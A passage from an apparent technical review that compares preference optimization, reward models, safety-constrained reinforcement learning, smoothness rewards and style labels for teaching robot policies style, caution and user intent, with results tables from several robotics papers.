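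Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences. Across all three groups, success reached 85.0% and satisfaction 82.5%, but with unfamiliar layouts they were only 37.5% and 28.4%. These results come from imitation, and the experiments didn't include DPO, GRPO or any other preference-optimization or reward-based method, so they don't show which approach follows a user's wishes better.

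Li and colleagues also limited the benchmark to preferences that software can measure, leaving out subjective judgments that have no observable measure. A developer could therefore use any of the benchmark's satisfaction scores as a reward, so even if DPO won on these tasks, that wouldn't show that the robot needed comparisons.

### Three ways to fold a shirt

A cloth-folding experiment gives the most direct test of preference losses on style. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) defined three folding procedures for each of three garment types (trousers, sleeves and T-shirts). A user could prefer any of the procedures, which gave nine preferences in all.

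The dataset for each preference contained 60 demonstrations of the wanted procedure and 60 of an unwanted one. An operator recorded 40 of the wanted demonstrations from scratch and collected the other 20 by taking over from a partly trained policy. The reference policy had learned the garment's remaining procedure from 100 demonstrations.

They compared plain imitation of the wanted demonstrations with DPO, KTO and two other preference losses, RPO and RKO. Relative preference optimization (RPO) contrasts each wanted example with all the unwanted ones in a batch, giving more weight to those that look more like it. RKO, the team's own method, adds this similarity weighting to KTO, which needs no pairs.

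Each policy made ten attempts per preference on real robot arms. The score was the share of the wanted picking and placing steps that it performed correctly, with 1 for a complete fold:

| Training | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirts | Average | Preferences on which it beat imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
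| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

DPO scored no higher than imitation on average, while RKO scored 0.13 higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.22 that accounts for chance variation in testing. Examples of the unwanted fold therefore helped with some losses, but not with DPO's. Part of RKO's lead may come from its starting point, because the preference methods began with a policy that already folded the garment another way, whereas the imitation baseline began with one trained on a separate folding task.

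The label came from the procedure the operator was following, not from a person comparing two folds, and a list of pick-and-place positions completely defines each procedure. Moletta and colleagues showed that a contrastive loss can help teach a style, but they didn't test whether it can learn a preference that nobody has written down. Their policies were also specialists trained for folding, not generalists.

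### Human labels for things a ruler can measure

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) used human labels to fine-tune diffusion policies that had learned two simulated tasks from demonstrations. For each preference, an annotator compared 1,024 pairs of states, and a reward model learned to predict the annotator's choices. PPO then trained the policy on the learned reward, with a penalty for deviating from the original policy.

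| Preference | Before | After | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pushing tool out of one corner | 0% of attempts | 100% of attempts | 98% | 90% |
| Stack one block centrally on another | 3.9 cm off at the end | 0.9 cm off | 88% | 92% |
| Line up the two blocks | 33° off at the end | 21° off | 88% | 96% |

The paper's text describes the first row as the percentages of attempts that entered the corner, but the rest of its account makes sense only if they are the percentages of attempts that stayed out.

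The policy changed in the intended direction each time. Avoiding the corner lowered success by eight points and raised the average length of an attempt from 58 to 120 steps. A reward that strongly favoured speed would have discouraged these longer attempts. The learned reward didn't include the original task, so the penalty had to preserve the policy's ability to do it. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too small, the policy largely lost the ability to push the block to its target.

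All three preferences are easy to measure, and for the two stacking preferences the labels followed the measured distance or angle. An engineer could have written the same rewards directly. The annotator compared single moments rather than movements, so the reward model couldn't learn whether the robot moved jerkily or swung the block past an obstacle.

### Human judgments of caution

The largest test of caution to use human raters involves robots that drive or walk. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) drew four possible paths on each of 187,920 camera images from recorded robot journeys. One was the path the robot had taken, two were rotated copies of it, and the fourth usually led towards the side an annotator had recommended. Eight annotators judged which path in each pair was safer or more appropriate, producing more than 1.1 million comparisons.

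The researchers then adapted three pretrained navigation policies in two ways. The first method trained the policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons for each image. The second fitted a reward model to all the comparisons and trained the policy to produce paths with a higher predicted reward, again with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The baseline imitated the paths in the recordings.

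| Change from the baseline | Imitating the winning path | Training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions on held-out recordings | −49.7% | −53.1% |
| Clearance from obstacles on held-out recordings | +19.8% | +23.3% |
| Collisions and interventions, real four-legged robot | −46.4% | −80.1% |
| Reaching the goal, real four-legged robot | +28.9 points | +35.6 points |

Two different updates, neither of them DPO, made the robots more cautious using the same rankings. This fits the four-cup example, where the ranking supplied the information and more than one method could use it.

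The experiment tests only part of what caution involves. Seneviratne and colleagues showed annotators lines on a still image, which is enough to judge whether a path runs close to a wall, but not how hard the robot would brake or what a pedestrian would do next. Clearance can also be measured, so a written penalty could discourage passing too close. The baseline was imitation rather than such a penalty, so the gains don't show that human judgment taught the robots something the penalty couldn't.

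Robot arms raise further problems, such as grip force, spills and people's hands in the workspace. Researchers have hardly tested asking people to compare robot-arm rollouts for caution. GRAPE's safety version reduced collisions, but it ranked rollouts with cost functions rather than human judgments.

### How a policy can lose all but one way of doing a task

Training with a success reward need not preserve two ways of shelving a cup, even if the reward gives both the same score, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*. When several rollouts earn the highest reward, a policy that always produces one of them scores as well as a policy that uses them all.

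A small calculation shows why training can drift towards one. Suppose a very simple policy has one adjustable score for each of three options, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. It lifts the cup by the handle 40% of the time and by the rim 20% of the time, and both always succeed. In the other 40% it misses. The policy gradient raises each score at a rate of

probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

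The average reward is 0.6, so the handle's score rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the rim's at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The robot gets better at lifting cups, but it also uses the handle in a growing share of its successes, even though both grips earn the same reward. The handle grip is reinforced more because the robot uses it more often. The ideal policy with a reference penalty would have kept the two-to-one ratio.

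In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in simulation. They trained diffusion policies on demonstrations with several solutions, then fine-tuned them with four reinforcement learning methods. A solution counted as retained if the policy succeeded in at least 80% of the attempts that used it. In the Avoid task, which has 24 solutions, the original policy could do 20. After fine-tuning, success was 98% to 100%, but the four methods retained averages of 1, 1, 2 and 6.3 solutions.

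All four methods did keep both solutions in a reaching task. In a lifting task, three of them succeeded at least 99% of the time but mastered only one of the two solutions. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the loss was worse in Avoid because its solutions differ in length and training favoured the shorter ones. When they added a reward for keeping solutions distinct, three of the methods retained 7 to 10 of the 24 solutions.

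A preference for short routes also affected the experiment by Ma and colleagues. They started with a policy that could take either of two routes around a wall, then trained it with 90% of the reward for success and 10% for an efficient path. The left route was slightly shorter, and ordinary reward maximization produced a policy that took it in 95% of successful attempts. When the researchers blocked that route, the policy failed.

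Their own method, Uni-TMPO, doesn't push only towards the highest reward. For a group of rollouts from the same start, it sets a target share for each one:

q_i = exp(β × R_i) / Σ_j exp(β × R_j)

R_i is the rollout's reward after standardizing within the group, and here a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. Two equally good rollouts get equal shares, which encourages the policy to keep both. The trained policy took the left route in 55% of its successes and could still use the right one when the left was blocked. Uni-TMPO also beat the reward-maximizing methods on five simulated tasks absent from training, by 4.4 points with π0 and 11.5 with π0.5.

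Keeping several solutions doesn't reveal which one a user prefers. Uni-TMPO skips any group in which all the rewards are equal, so it would not update the policy on the four successful placements. But variety helps with learning preferences later. If training for success has eliminated the rim grip, a user who prefers it will never see it in a pair of new rollouts and so can't choose it.

### Raters who disagree

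Raters can agree closely when they share a standard. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored the quality of robot rollouts from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. The navigation annotators agreed on 79.3% of comparisons, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.72.

Disagreement can also reflect real differences in what people want. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) is a benchmark of individual preferences in which people choose suitable robot actions for a pictured scene. It doesn't count differences between people as errors, and it checks quality by testing whether the same person gives the same answer again.

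Pooling such answers can give a minority's preference less weight than its share of the vote. Suppose the reference policy delivers tea briskly half the time and slowly half the time, and 60% of raters prefer brisk delivery. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × gap) = 0.6. At β = 0.1, the gap is about 4.05, which makes brisk delivery e^4.05, or about 58, times as likely as slow. The robot then delivers briskly about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred slow delivery. In theory, fitting a reward model to the same votes and optimizing it with the same β gives the same result.

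Preference optimization can therefore narrow a policy as much as reward maximization can. A larger β preserves more variety but weakens the effect of preferences that everyone shares. A household robot could instead learn from each user's rankings separately, but it would need enough comparisons from each one. Switching between named styles on command is a different goal, as *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out.

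### Pairs that differ in several respects

Even one consistent rater can give ambiguous answers. Suppose that in every pair, the preferred delivery spilled 10 millilitres less and took 5 seconds longer. Let a be the value of each millilitre saved and b the value of each extra second. The answers depend only on the total difference in reward, 10a + 5b. A rater who cares only about spills, with a = 0.2 and b = 0, would therefore give the same answers as one who only prefers slower deliveries, with a = 0 and b = 0.4. A policy trained on these pairs may learn to take longer than necessary.

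Instructions to raters also often combine several qualities. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared successful robot demonstrations from two collection methods. They gave a single answer based on whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether the movement was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the recording would make good training data. The new method won 69.7% of the comparisons. This is useful as an overall verdict, but a safety reward trained on those answers would also reflect the other criteria.

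Success can influence the rater too. Someone who sees the cup reach the shelf may assume that the robot carried it well. *VABench* (2026) examined this with annotators who judged rollouts on nine criteria. On two of them, finding the right target and using the right kind of manipulation, the labels matched task success in only about 31% of episodes. The annotators gave good marks to more than 1,100 failed attempts, so they weren't just copying the outcome. However, they never gave a successful attempt a bad mark on either criterion, so those labels couldn't help a robot choose between two successes.

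If a developer compares successes only with other successes, whether the robot succeeded can't influence the choice. To separate the effect of spills from that of speed, the developer also needs some pairs in which the cleaner delivery was also faster, or in which both deliveries took equally long. If the robot never produces such pairs, the developer can ask about each quality separately, as Torne and colleagues did with their toast-moving robot.

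## Can style, caution and user intent be taught without comparisons?

Style, caution and user intent can be taught without comparisons if someone can name, measure or demonstrate the behaviour. Reinforcement learning can limit how much danger a robot causes, a reward can include a formula for smoothness, and labelled demonstrations can teach a policy to switch styles on command. Comparisons may still be the easiest way to learn what people want when they can recognise it but can't define it. Even then, it can be expressed as a reward, because fitting a model to the comparisons produces one.

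### A limit on danger

An ordinary penalty lets a policy trade safety for task success. If delivering the tea earns a reward of 1 and touching a hot hob subtracts 0.2, touching the hob increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. A developer may find it easier to limit such contacts than to choose the right penalty for them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA with a limit of this kind. Their method looks for the policy π that does the following:

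maximize J_r(π), subject to J_i(π) ≤ b_i for every hazard i

J_r is the expected task reward, J_i is the expected cost from hazard i, and b_i is the most the developer will accept. The Lagrangian form of this problem replaces each limit with an adjustable price λ_i:

minimize over π, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: −J_r(π) + Σ_i λ_i × [J_i(π) − b_i]

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy exceeds a limit and falls once the policy is within it. PPO updates the policy using roughly the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

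In training, the team added the costs of all the hazards together and used a single limit b and a single price:

λ_new = λ + α × [J_c(π) − b]

For a navigation task, the limit was about 2.3, a fifth of the cost that ordinary reinforcement learning had settled at. With the team's step size of α = 0.035, one update raises λ by about 0.32 when the policy's cost is 11.6.

Five hazards each add 1 to the cost when they occur:

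- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but can't see now.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages or displaces fragile items near the object it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it knocks down something precariously balanced, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something hazardous in itself, such as a lit stove.

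The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot with an arm, in homes it had not seen during training. Each task had 171 to 200 test scenes. The cells below give the success rate, followed by the average safety cost per rollout:

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on the task alone | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
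| The same, with a fixed safety penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety limit | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with reinforcement learning on the task alone, the limit reduced the total unsafe-behavior score over the three tasks by 83.6%. Average success was 3 points higher, which could be due to chance, but there was no sign that making the robot safer reduced its success. The fixed penalty did worse on both measures in all three tasks. In a separate test, the adjustable penalty gave higher success than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

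The policy also stayed cautious when it couldn't succeed. On tasks that were practically impossible for every policy, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained on the task alone. Comparisons between successful deliveries would not include such situations.

### Rare dangers and dangers nobody listed

An explicit limit suits rare dangers that someone can name. Suppose the robot touches the hot hob in 1% of ordinary rollouts. Out of 100 random pairs, only about two will contain one rollout with a contact and one without. Even in those two, the DPO loss gives a burn no more weight than a few spilled drops.

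A simulator can instead put a hob beside the cup in every scene and count each contact. These staged scenes matter as much as the limit. When *SafeVLA* trained its policy in single rooms without the listed hazards, the cost on the navigation task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. People don't need to compare pairs of rollouts from the staged scenes if software can already detect the contact.

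A policy can meet a single limit on the total by reducing common hazards while a rarer one gets worse. In a breakdown by hazard, the total was 1.8, down from 12.0 with reinforcement learning on the task alone, but contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per rollout. If the test used 200 scenes, that is about 13 contacts compared with 4, so the rise may be due to chance. Separate limits, or a heavier weight on the worst hazards, would address this. The team acknowledges that its costs ignore severity.

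Limiting the average safety cost doesn't rule out a bad rollout. Nine harmless rollouts and one with a cost of 23 still average 2.3. *VLSA* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning doesn't enforce the limit once the robot is running, and adds a safety layer that does. *ShieldVLA* (2026) instead learns to estimate which situations the robot can still get out of safely. It trains the robot to pursue the task reward in those situations and to recover when it is close to leaving them. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

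None of SafeVLA's five hazards involves people. If the robot swung a cup past someone's face without hitting anything, the cost would be zero. A person ranking videos of the robot could mark that delivery down even if they hadn't thought of the danger beforehand. This is the best argument for using comparisons to teach caution, although the danger still has to be visible in the videos.

The team also tested the policy on five further kinds of unsafe behaviour that GPT-4 had identified in rollouts, such as hitting walls and misusing electrical appliances. Their total cost was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for reinforcement learning on the task alone. But the original five hazards covered 95% to 100% of the same incidents, so training had already penalised nearly all of this behaviour. The test therefore gives little evidence about dangers that the cost left out.

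Listing more physical hazards won't prevent all unsafe behaviour. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) notes that constraint methods assume someone has specified the hazard in terms of the robot's state or controls, but unsafe behaviour often starts with a misread image or instruction. ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from a vision-language model with a written rubric, so people don't have to assign the scores by hand, though someone still has to write the rubric.

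The evidence also comes mostly from simulation. *SafeVLA* demonstrated obstacle avoidance on a real two-armed robot but reported no success or safety-cost figures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and finds limited evidence of any kind for safety built into the policy itself. A real robot can't touch a hot hob thousands of times to learn about burns, so *SafeDojo* (2026) trains with safety costs predicted by a world model.

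### A formula for smoothness

Smoothness is an aspect of style that software can measure. In *SmoothVLA*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured it using jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They found that reinforcement learning on success alone made OpenVLA's movements rougher, with average jerk on LIBERO rising from 0.374 m/s³ after imitation to 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning.

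They then gave each rollout the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.2 × average jerk)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so even a smooth failure gets a reward of 0. A plain success reward scores all successes equally, while this formula gives smoother ones a higher reward. Suppose four successful deliveries have an average jerk of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. Their rewards are 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The person's ranking of four cup placements produced the same advantages.

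The differences in reward are tiny, but GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the resulting advantages are not. If the roughest of the four had failed instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.40 and the other three would have nearly equal advantages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The policy therefore learns mostly to succeed while some of its attempts still fail, and mostly to move smoothly once whole groups succeed.

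The trained policy was 13.8% smoother than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.5% smoother than the one trained by imitation. (The two percentages imply slightly different values for its jerk, about 0.347 and 0.357.) The team also put the smoothness measure through DPO, with similar effects on success:

| Training | Success in the original scenes | Success after changes to wording, light, background or layout |
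|---|---|---|
| GRPO, success only | 84.5% | 39.2% |
| GRPO with smoothness | 85.6% | 46.2% |
| DPO | 84.2% | 39.2% |
| DPO with smoothness | 85.2% | 44.8% |

The one-point gains in the original scenes could easily be noise. The larger gains in changed scenes suggest that smoother motion did not reduce success, at least in simulation. When *SmoothVLA* replaced the jerk term with random numbers, success with GRPO fell slightly, so random variation in the reward does not explain the benefit.

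As with GRAPE's written cost functions, the policy learns only what the formula measures. Because the reward averages jerk over time, a robot could halve its average jerk by standing still for as long as it moves. It could also earn a high reward while swinging the cup smoothly past someone's face. A developer who cares about pauses or distance from people has to add a reward term for each.

### Choosing a style by name

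User intent is harder to write as a formula because it varies from person to person. One alternative is to let the user name the style. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* describes SPT, a method for doing this on new tasks without labelling new demonstrations.

SPT begins with demonstrations of several tasks, each labelled with a style such as "grasp low" or "grasp high". One model learns from these to act in a requested style and to recognise the style of a demonstration. The developer then collects unlabelled demonstrations of a new task in a mixture of styles. A frozen copy of the model labels them, and the policy trains on them with the labels added to the instructions. At run time, the user might ask the robot to "pick up the cup and place it on the plate while grasping it low".

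The researchers tested five style choices in simulation, including the height of the grip and how wide a path the robot takes around an obstacle. For each choice, they had 1,600 labelled demonstrations from eight tasks and 100 unlabelled ones from a new task. The model labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. The policy followed the requested style in 83.8% of rollouts, compared with 59.4% for a policy fine-tuned on the new task without style labels. Task success was nearly the same, at 89.2% and 88.0%.

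On a real robot arm, the method transferred path choices from pick-and-place to pushing a bowl, and shot choices from air hockey to billiards. With it, the robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials (92.5%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) for the ordinary policy. Each request had two possible values, so the ordinary policy did barely better than a policy that ignored the request, which would be right about half the time.

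Two of the simulated choices, where to place an object and how high to grip it, show what the labels contribute. The percentages are for placement first and grip second:

| Training on the new task | Task success | Style followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 85% | 80%, 88% |
| 100 demonstrations without labels | 69%, 95% | 52%, 50% |
| 100 demonstrations with SPT's labels | 86%, 95% | 83%, 90% |
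| 10 demonstrations with correct labels | 81%, 91% | 75%, 86% |
| 100 demonstrations with correct labels | 84%, 98% | 98%, 96% |

The policy could already follow style requests on the new task, but fine-tuning without labels erased that ability. The unlabelled data paired the same instruction with both styles, so it did not link wording to movement. In the fourth row, labelling ten demonstrations by hand preserved most of the control, which is encouraging for a developer with little time.

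When most users like their tea delivered briskly and the rest like it delivered slowly, DPO on their pooled preferences can make the robot almost always brisk. A policy that accepts "briskly" or "slowly" as a command can serve both groups without anyone deciding which is better, but each user has to know what they want and ask for it. A policy tuned to a ranking has a sensible default for users who say nothing. That default matters more for caution than for style, because nobody should have to ask a robot to keep hot tea away from their face.

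The policy that Torne and colleagues trained on people's comparisons also lets users set a target for each named criterion when it runs. SPT shows that labels can provide the same control without comparisons when the styles have names. The names come from a fixed list, though, and the demonstrations have to include each style. If nobody demonstrated holding the cup by its rim, adding the word "rim" to an instruction won't teach the robot to do it.

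### Asking π0.7 for speed, quality or a particular step

π0.7 accepts broader instructions about how to do a task. Ai and colleagues trained it with prompts that can include the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. Software measured the length, and people supplied the scores and marked the mistakes. Their ratings are human judgments of how well the robot performed, but they aren't comparisons.

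These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. In a laundry experiment, the team trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of its demonstrations, and on all of them. Performance kept improving as the team added worse data if the models had the labels, but could decline if they didn't.

However, every reported experiment that used these fields requested quality 5, no mistakes and a length near the fast end of the training episodes. The results don't show whether a user can get the robot to handle tea slowly and gently by asking. A request for a long episode might produce a careful delivery or a hesitant one, because slower episodes in the training data often contained more mistakes. A quality score also combines everything the annotators thought was good, so it can't separate fewer spills from neater placement on the shelf.

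Language offers more control over individual steps. A person used instructions such as "open the air fryer" to coach π0.7 through loading an air fryer, a task absent from its robot data. The team then used instructions from coaching sessions to train a second policy that prompts π0.7, so the robot could do the task alone. π0.7 can also accept an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which can specify a grip or position that is hard to describe in words. The reported images came from a world model rather than from users.

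For user intent, this means someone can say "the blue cup" when the robot reaches for the white one. It doesn't help if the user doesn't think to specify a cup. Other models may ignore such requests, as π0.5 mostly did with the written preferences in *LIBERO-PeRM*.

### Eliciting a wish and expressing it

The claim that only comparisons can teach style, caution and user intent combines a question about elicitation (how to find out what someone wants) with one about expression (whether a reward can represent it).

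Comparisons make it easier for people to express what they want, because they don't need a formula. They don't have to decide how many seconds a spilled drop is worth, or remember what they meant by 4 out of 5 last week. Ratings can also work, since the experts in *Eval-Actions* agreed closely on theirs. But none of the experiments above collected comparisons, ratings and written rules from the same people about the same vague wish, so they can't show which method captures it best.

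Whatever the usual preference methods learn about style, caution or user intent can be expressed as a reward. A Bradley-Terry reward model and DPO both give each rollout a reward, although DPO's is implicit. If either method has learned what neatness is, its reward measures how neat each rollout was. That reward may depend on millions of parameters that no engineer could have written by hand, but reinforcement learning can maximize it like any other.

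People can also give answers that no reward fits. Suppose someone prefers delivery A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three rewards can be ordered that way. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle either, and if the three comparisons are equally common, its best fit gives all three deliveries the same reward. Training with the standard DPO loss instead wouldn't preserve the cycle.

### What a step-by-step reward can't express

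A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any such reward. They proved this for each of three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of rollouts.

One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going left is as acceptable as always going right, up or down, but no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies better than all others.

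A kitchen version makes the reason visible. A two-handed robot has to move a cup and then a saucer. The user doesn't care which hand it uses, as long as it uses the same one for both. The hands return to rest in between, so the scene doesn't show which hand moved the cup. Let the rewards be a and b for moving the cup with the left and right hand, and c and d for moving the saucer with the left and right hand:

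| Hands used | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The engineer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable rollouts score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Rewarding the whole history solves the problem. The software waits until the robot has moved both objects, then gives 1 if the hands matched and 0 if they didn't. Recording the first hand as part of the state also works, because the reward for the second movement can then depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov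 rewards combined can also characterise any set of deterministic policies.

Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, which may make such rewards hard to learn. Robot developers already use them, though. A penalty for hitting an object the robot saw earlier depends on past images, and SmoothVLA and the reward implied by TPO both score whole rollouts. If a person can rank a finite set of rollouts consistently, with or without ties, a reward on whole rollouts can reproduce the ranking by giving better ones higher numbers.

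A reward for individual rollouts can't express a wish about the robot's habits across rollouts. Suppose a user wants the robot to use each hand half the time, to spread the wear. A policy that does so earns the average of the left-handed and right-handed rewards, which is never more than the better of the two, so the mixture can't be strictly best. Comparing individual rollouts can't reveal the wish either, because each one shows only one choice of hand. The user would have to compare batches of rollouts, and a reward would have to score batches too.

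## Can comparisons and task rewards be used together?

Developers can combine comparisons and task rewards, and the best-tested way is to train a reward model partly on comparisons and then run reinforcement learning on its scores. On a real robot, this raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in under an hour, but the comparisons covered only how well the robot did the task. To teach care or neatness, a developer could first train the robot to succeed and then ask people which of its successful attempts they prefer, but no robot study seems to have tested that order. A developer can also add a preference score to the task reward, and the result then depends on how much weight the score gets.

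### Comparisons that train a reward model

Software can easily label an expert's video with progress by assuming that frame t of T is t/T of the way through the task. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, since the robot may get halfway and then drop the object it is carrying. But a success is better than a failure, so a comparison can use both.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used this idea to train one reward model for many robots and tasks. They gathered more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot, and software built the pairs without any new human labels:

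- **Same task:** two attempts at one instruction, where the winner succeeded or got further.
- **Different tasks:** two videos with an instruction that fits only one of them, which wins.
- **Rewound video:** an expert's video and a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The original wins.

The model receives the instruction and eight frames from each video. Its training loss has three parts:

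L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

L_pref penalizes the model for giving the winner a low probability. L_prog trains it to estimate progress in each frame of the first video, and L_succ trains it to recognize when the task is complete. Once trained, the model can score a single video, so reinforcement learning can use the progress estimate as a reward after every step.

Adding comparisons to training made the scores better at ranking attempts. Liang and colleagues tested how well each version of the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes, using a measure where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. Training on progress and success without comparisons gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the data raised it further to 0.64.

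Liang and colleagues then used their reward model to improve π0 on a real arm. Their reinforcement learning method, DSRL, leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small policy to choose the noise from which π0 generates each movement. They also used the reward model to detect when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. After at most 45 minutes, success on a one-stage task had risen from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, an earlier model that scores progress from 1 to 5, success reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Liang and colleagues' model but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

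Each policy had 20 test trials, so the 30-point lead on the one-stage task has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 53 points. Success was similar in a separate test on two other real tasks. Tan and colleagues' small specialist policies averaged 83% success when trained with Robometer's scores, compared with 92% when trained with the team's own evaluator, which they kept updating as the robot practised. Each figure comes from one training run per task.

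None of this teaches the robot to carry tea gently, because the pairs contrast only better and worse progress. Sampling eight frames from each video can also miss a brief jolt, and Liang and colleagues note that the model can't sense contact force.

A developer who cares about such things has to add comparisons that show them. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a small-scale version of this for adapting a pretrained policy to humanoid robots. People compared 100 pairs of attempts, and the developers used their answers to choose among several reward sequences proposed by a vision-language model. The developers then trained a reward model on the chosen sequences to score progress, quality and safety, and used it unchanged for every task and round of training. As the policy improves, its attempts may look less like those 100 pairs, and reinforcement learning could then exploit movements that the reward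 model scores too highly.

### What SPEAR shows about starting from nothing

A vision-language model can also supply the comparisons while the robot is learning. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare camera images from a robot's attempts at six simulated tasks, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and trained the policy with an off-policy algorithm. Average success reached 88.9%. The paper reports a lead of 23.3 percentage points over the strongest baseline that used a vision-language model, but that baseline scored 65.1% in the final results, which makes the lead 23.8 points.

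Because SPEAR doesn't start from a pretrained policy, its robot's first movements are random, and comparing them teaches the reward model almost nothing. It therefore starts with a rough reward that the vision-language model writes as code, such as one based on the distance to a drawer handle. It switches to the learned reward when the policy stops improving with the rough one, and mixes in random movements to keep the attempts varied. In a test with simulated answers, the success rate was 24.8% with neither the rough reward nor the added random movements, and 88.3% with both.

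A generalist policy that already succeeds 40% of the time would need this help much less, but it would have to keep its other skills while it learns. SPEAR doesn't test this, because its policy starts with no pretrained skills. The 88.9% therefore shows that comparisons from a model can train a policy from scratch, but it is weak evidence of how well they would adapt a generalist.

The comparisons may also get harder as the policy improves. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested five vision-language models on pairs of images from the same demonstration. When the images were at most five frames apart, the models declined to answer 76% of the time and were right in 61.5% of the answers they gave. When the images were more than 30 frames apart, they declined 28% of the time and were right in 99.7% of the answers they gave. Two successful deliveries of a cup can end in almost identical images, so a model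 may be least helpful for the comparisons that would teach the policy to be neat.

With SPEAR, a real robot also learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. The paper reports how many steps each policy took to converge, but not its success rate. Comparisons alone weren't enough, because the robot sometimes pushed too hard on a handle. The team therefore restricted its workspace and added a small penalty for movements that an obstacle blocked.

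### Success first, then a choice among successes

Another approach is to train the robot on a success reward until it rarely fails, then ask people to compare pairs of successful attempts. The second stage could use a DPO-style loss or a reward model. People would no longer spend time comparing a delivered cup with a dropped one, since software can make that comparison.

In the closest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues trained already successful diffusion policies on human comparisons and measured both success and the preferred behaviour. But those policies had learned from demonstrations alone, without reinforcement learning on success. *STARE-VLA* (2025) also describes a preference stage after imitation, but it pairs successes with failures. GRAPE's repeated rounds likewise used a score weighted mostly towards success.

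In theory, the order of the stages makes no difference. Suppose training on a task reward r reaches the ideal policy for a penalty weight β₁. The developer then uses that policy as the reference policy for training on a preference score s, with a penalty weight β₂. Each stage multiplies the probability of a rollout by its own factor, so apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the result is

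π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β₁) × exp(s(x, y) / β₂)

Swapping the stages gives the same product, and so does a single stage that maximizes r + (β₁ / β₂) × s with penalty weight β₁. A developer who trains in stages therefore still has to decide how much the preference should count, and does so by choosing β₂.

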